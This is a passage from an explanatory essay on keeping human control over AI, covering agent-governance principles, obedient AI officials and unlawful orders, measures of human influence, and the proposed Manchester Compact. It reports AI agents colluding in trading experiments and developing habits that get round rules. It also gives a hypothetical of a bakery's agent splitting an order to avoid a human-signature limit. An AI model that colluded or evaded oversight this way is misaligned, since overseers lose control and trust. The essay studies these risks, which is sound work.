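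| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established reviewers gain too much power |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound apart from whether it is important | Poor coordination between the two |
| Independence | Reviewers run on different models and judge before seeing one another's reviews | The models may still share errors |
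| Correction | Agents earn credit for finding mistakes in published papers | Pointless challenges |
| Human direction | People set the goals and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue what the journal can measure and miss the unexpected |
| Adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

Human direction is the most important principle for human control. Törnberg borrows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules about who holds authority and rules for everyday work. If a city council handed its dental service to AI agents, the council would decide how long a child may wait and what risks are acceptable, while the agents would book appointments and move dentists between clinics. The council would not approve each booking, but it would have to answer to the people affected by its goals. The agents' operators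 would also have to be identifiable, since fining an agent that someone can copy or delete achieves little.

The principles still need testing. Törnberg wants researchers to give the same agents the same tasks under different rules and compare the results, which nobody can do with human societies. He has built a journal, MoltJournal, that puts five of the principles into practice. In the trading experiments, agents stopped colluding only under strict enforcement. This suggests that rules can work, though a journal or a city service is much more complicated than a simulated market.

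Törnberg acknowledges that experiments can show whether agents keep to the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate. His design also assumes that the residents affected can hold the council to account, but he doesn't explain how. Agents that follow the council's goals strengthen the residents' control if this assumption holds. Otherwise, they carry out a policy that the residents have no means of changing.

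### Officials who can refuse an order

The danger is greatest when the person at the top gives an unlawful order. Suppose a minister tells the electoral office to remove 50,000 of her opponents' supporters from the register, and ten officials must each do part of the work in turn. Suppose also that each human official has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, and a 1 per cent chance of failing to carry out a lawful one, while an AI official always obeys.

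| Who carries out the order | Chance that a lawful order succeeds | Chance that an unlawful order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 90% | 35% |
| Nine AI officials and one person | 99% | 90% |
| Ten AI officials | 100% | 100% |

The AI officials serve the minister better in both cases. If she is carrying out what voters chose, they serve the voters better too. But her opponents lose a protection that existed only because she needed human officials, and replacing nine of the ten removes most of it.

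The invented 10 per cent may overstate how likely human officials are to refuse an unlawful order. Most of those who ran Robodebt went along with it. If officials are no more likely to refuse an unlawful order than to bungle a lawful one, the public loses nothing when they are replaced. Their refusals are also not independent in practice, since an official may find it easier to refuse after a colleague has.

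An official's refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor. But the resignations made the order a public scandal, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. He left office the following year. If obedient machines had held these posts, they would have dismissed the first prosecutor without the resignations that caused the scandal.

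Officials have also used their discretion against the public. For decades, registrars in the American South turned away Black citizens who had a constitutional right to vote, and in 1965 the federal government began sending its own examiners to register them. Obedient AI registrars would have registered those citizens as soon as someone with authority ordered it, but would have excluded them all if the state government had controlled the software and ordered that instead.

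Developers could build AI officials that refuse unlawful orders. This would restore some of the protection that human conscience provides, perhaps more reliably, but somebody has to decide what the AI will count as unlawful. A minister who can have the model retrained can stop it from refusing her orders in every office at once. The protection would be stronger if changes to the model needed approval from a court or the parliamentary opposition, and if an independent body received a record of every refusal. The public would then depend on those institutions instead of on thousands of individual officials.

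### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that start with measurement. They would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest measuring how much of the culture people read and watch is human work, how complicated the state's laws have become, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

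Most of these figures would require companies and governments to keep and disclose records they may not want to publish. It would also be hard to tell who made a decision. A manager who approves 98 of an AI's 100 recommendations may be signing without reading them, or the recommendations may be good.

One way to tell the difference is to adapt the test for informational closure. The company would ask managers to record their own views before seeing the AI's recommendation. If managers and the AI disagreed on 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the company followed the AI in 95 of those, the managers would have had little influence. They would still matter if the company followed them in 60. Companies that knew regulators were watching this figure might let managers win on unimportant questions, so the test would have to account for how much was at stake.

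Kulveit and colleagues also want to limit AI's influence directly. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for human participation. Such limits would reduce AI's benefits, so companies would have a reason to evade them. For example, if the law required a human signature on orders above $5,000, the bakery's agent could split its $5,600 flour order in two. Countries that adopt the limits may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps.

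They would use the time gained to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can still understand, and better forecasts of policies' effects. But they doubt that letting citizens vote on everything would be enough, because AI-made culture may shape what citizens want. They admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of a society in which highly capable AI does much of the work and people keep real influence, so they also call for basic research on how to keep a whole system of people, institutions and AI serving human interests.

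### The proposed Manchester Compact

Limits on AI would work better if many countries adopted them together. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), Britain wants to agree this "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The plan has four parts:

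- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first part. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advised Burnham in a letter that no known method ensures a model will consistently act as its developers intend. Governments would therefore have to hold back some models or accept a lower standard, such as being able to detect most failures and stop the system in time. Reporting and independent checks are more feasible now, though they require companies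 to give outsiders access to models and records.

Political support is uncertain. In September, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reported that Washington would press the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham's four parts do not strictly need a new body, so shared standards might avoid this objection. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) considers the support of both the United States and China necessary. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as further obstacles.

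G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each country would still have to pass laws to enforce the compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain itself plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting might produce more consistent rules, but if the talks drag on, British citizens will have neither the agreement nor the law.

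The principle that humans must keep control also does not specify which humans should have it. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but several G20 members do not have such governments. A ruler whose AI police obeyed every order could claim to fully satisfy the first part of the compact. Independent checks and public reports of incidents would help the people being policed more, provided the experts can examine how the government uses AI as well as how companies build it.
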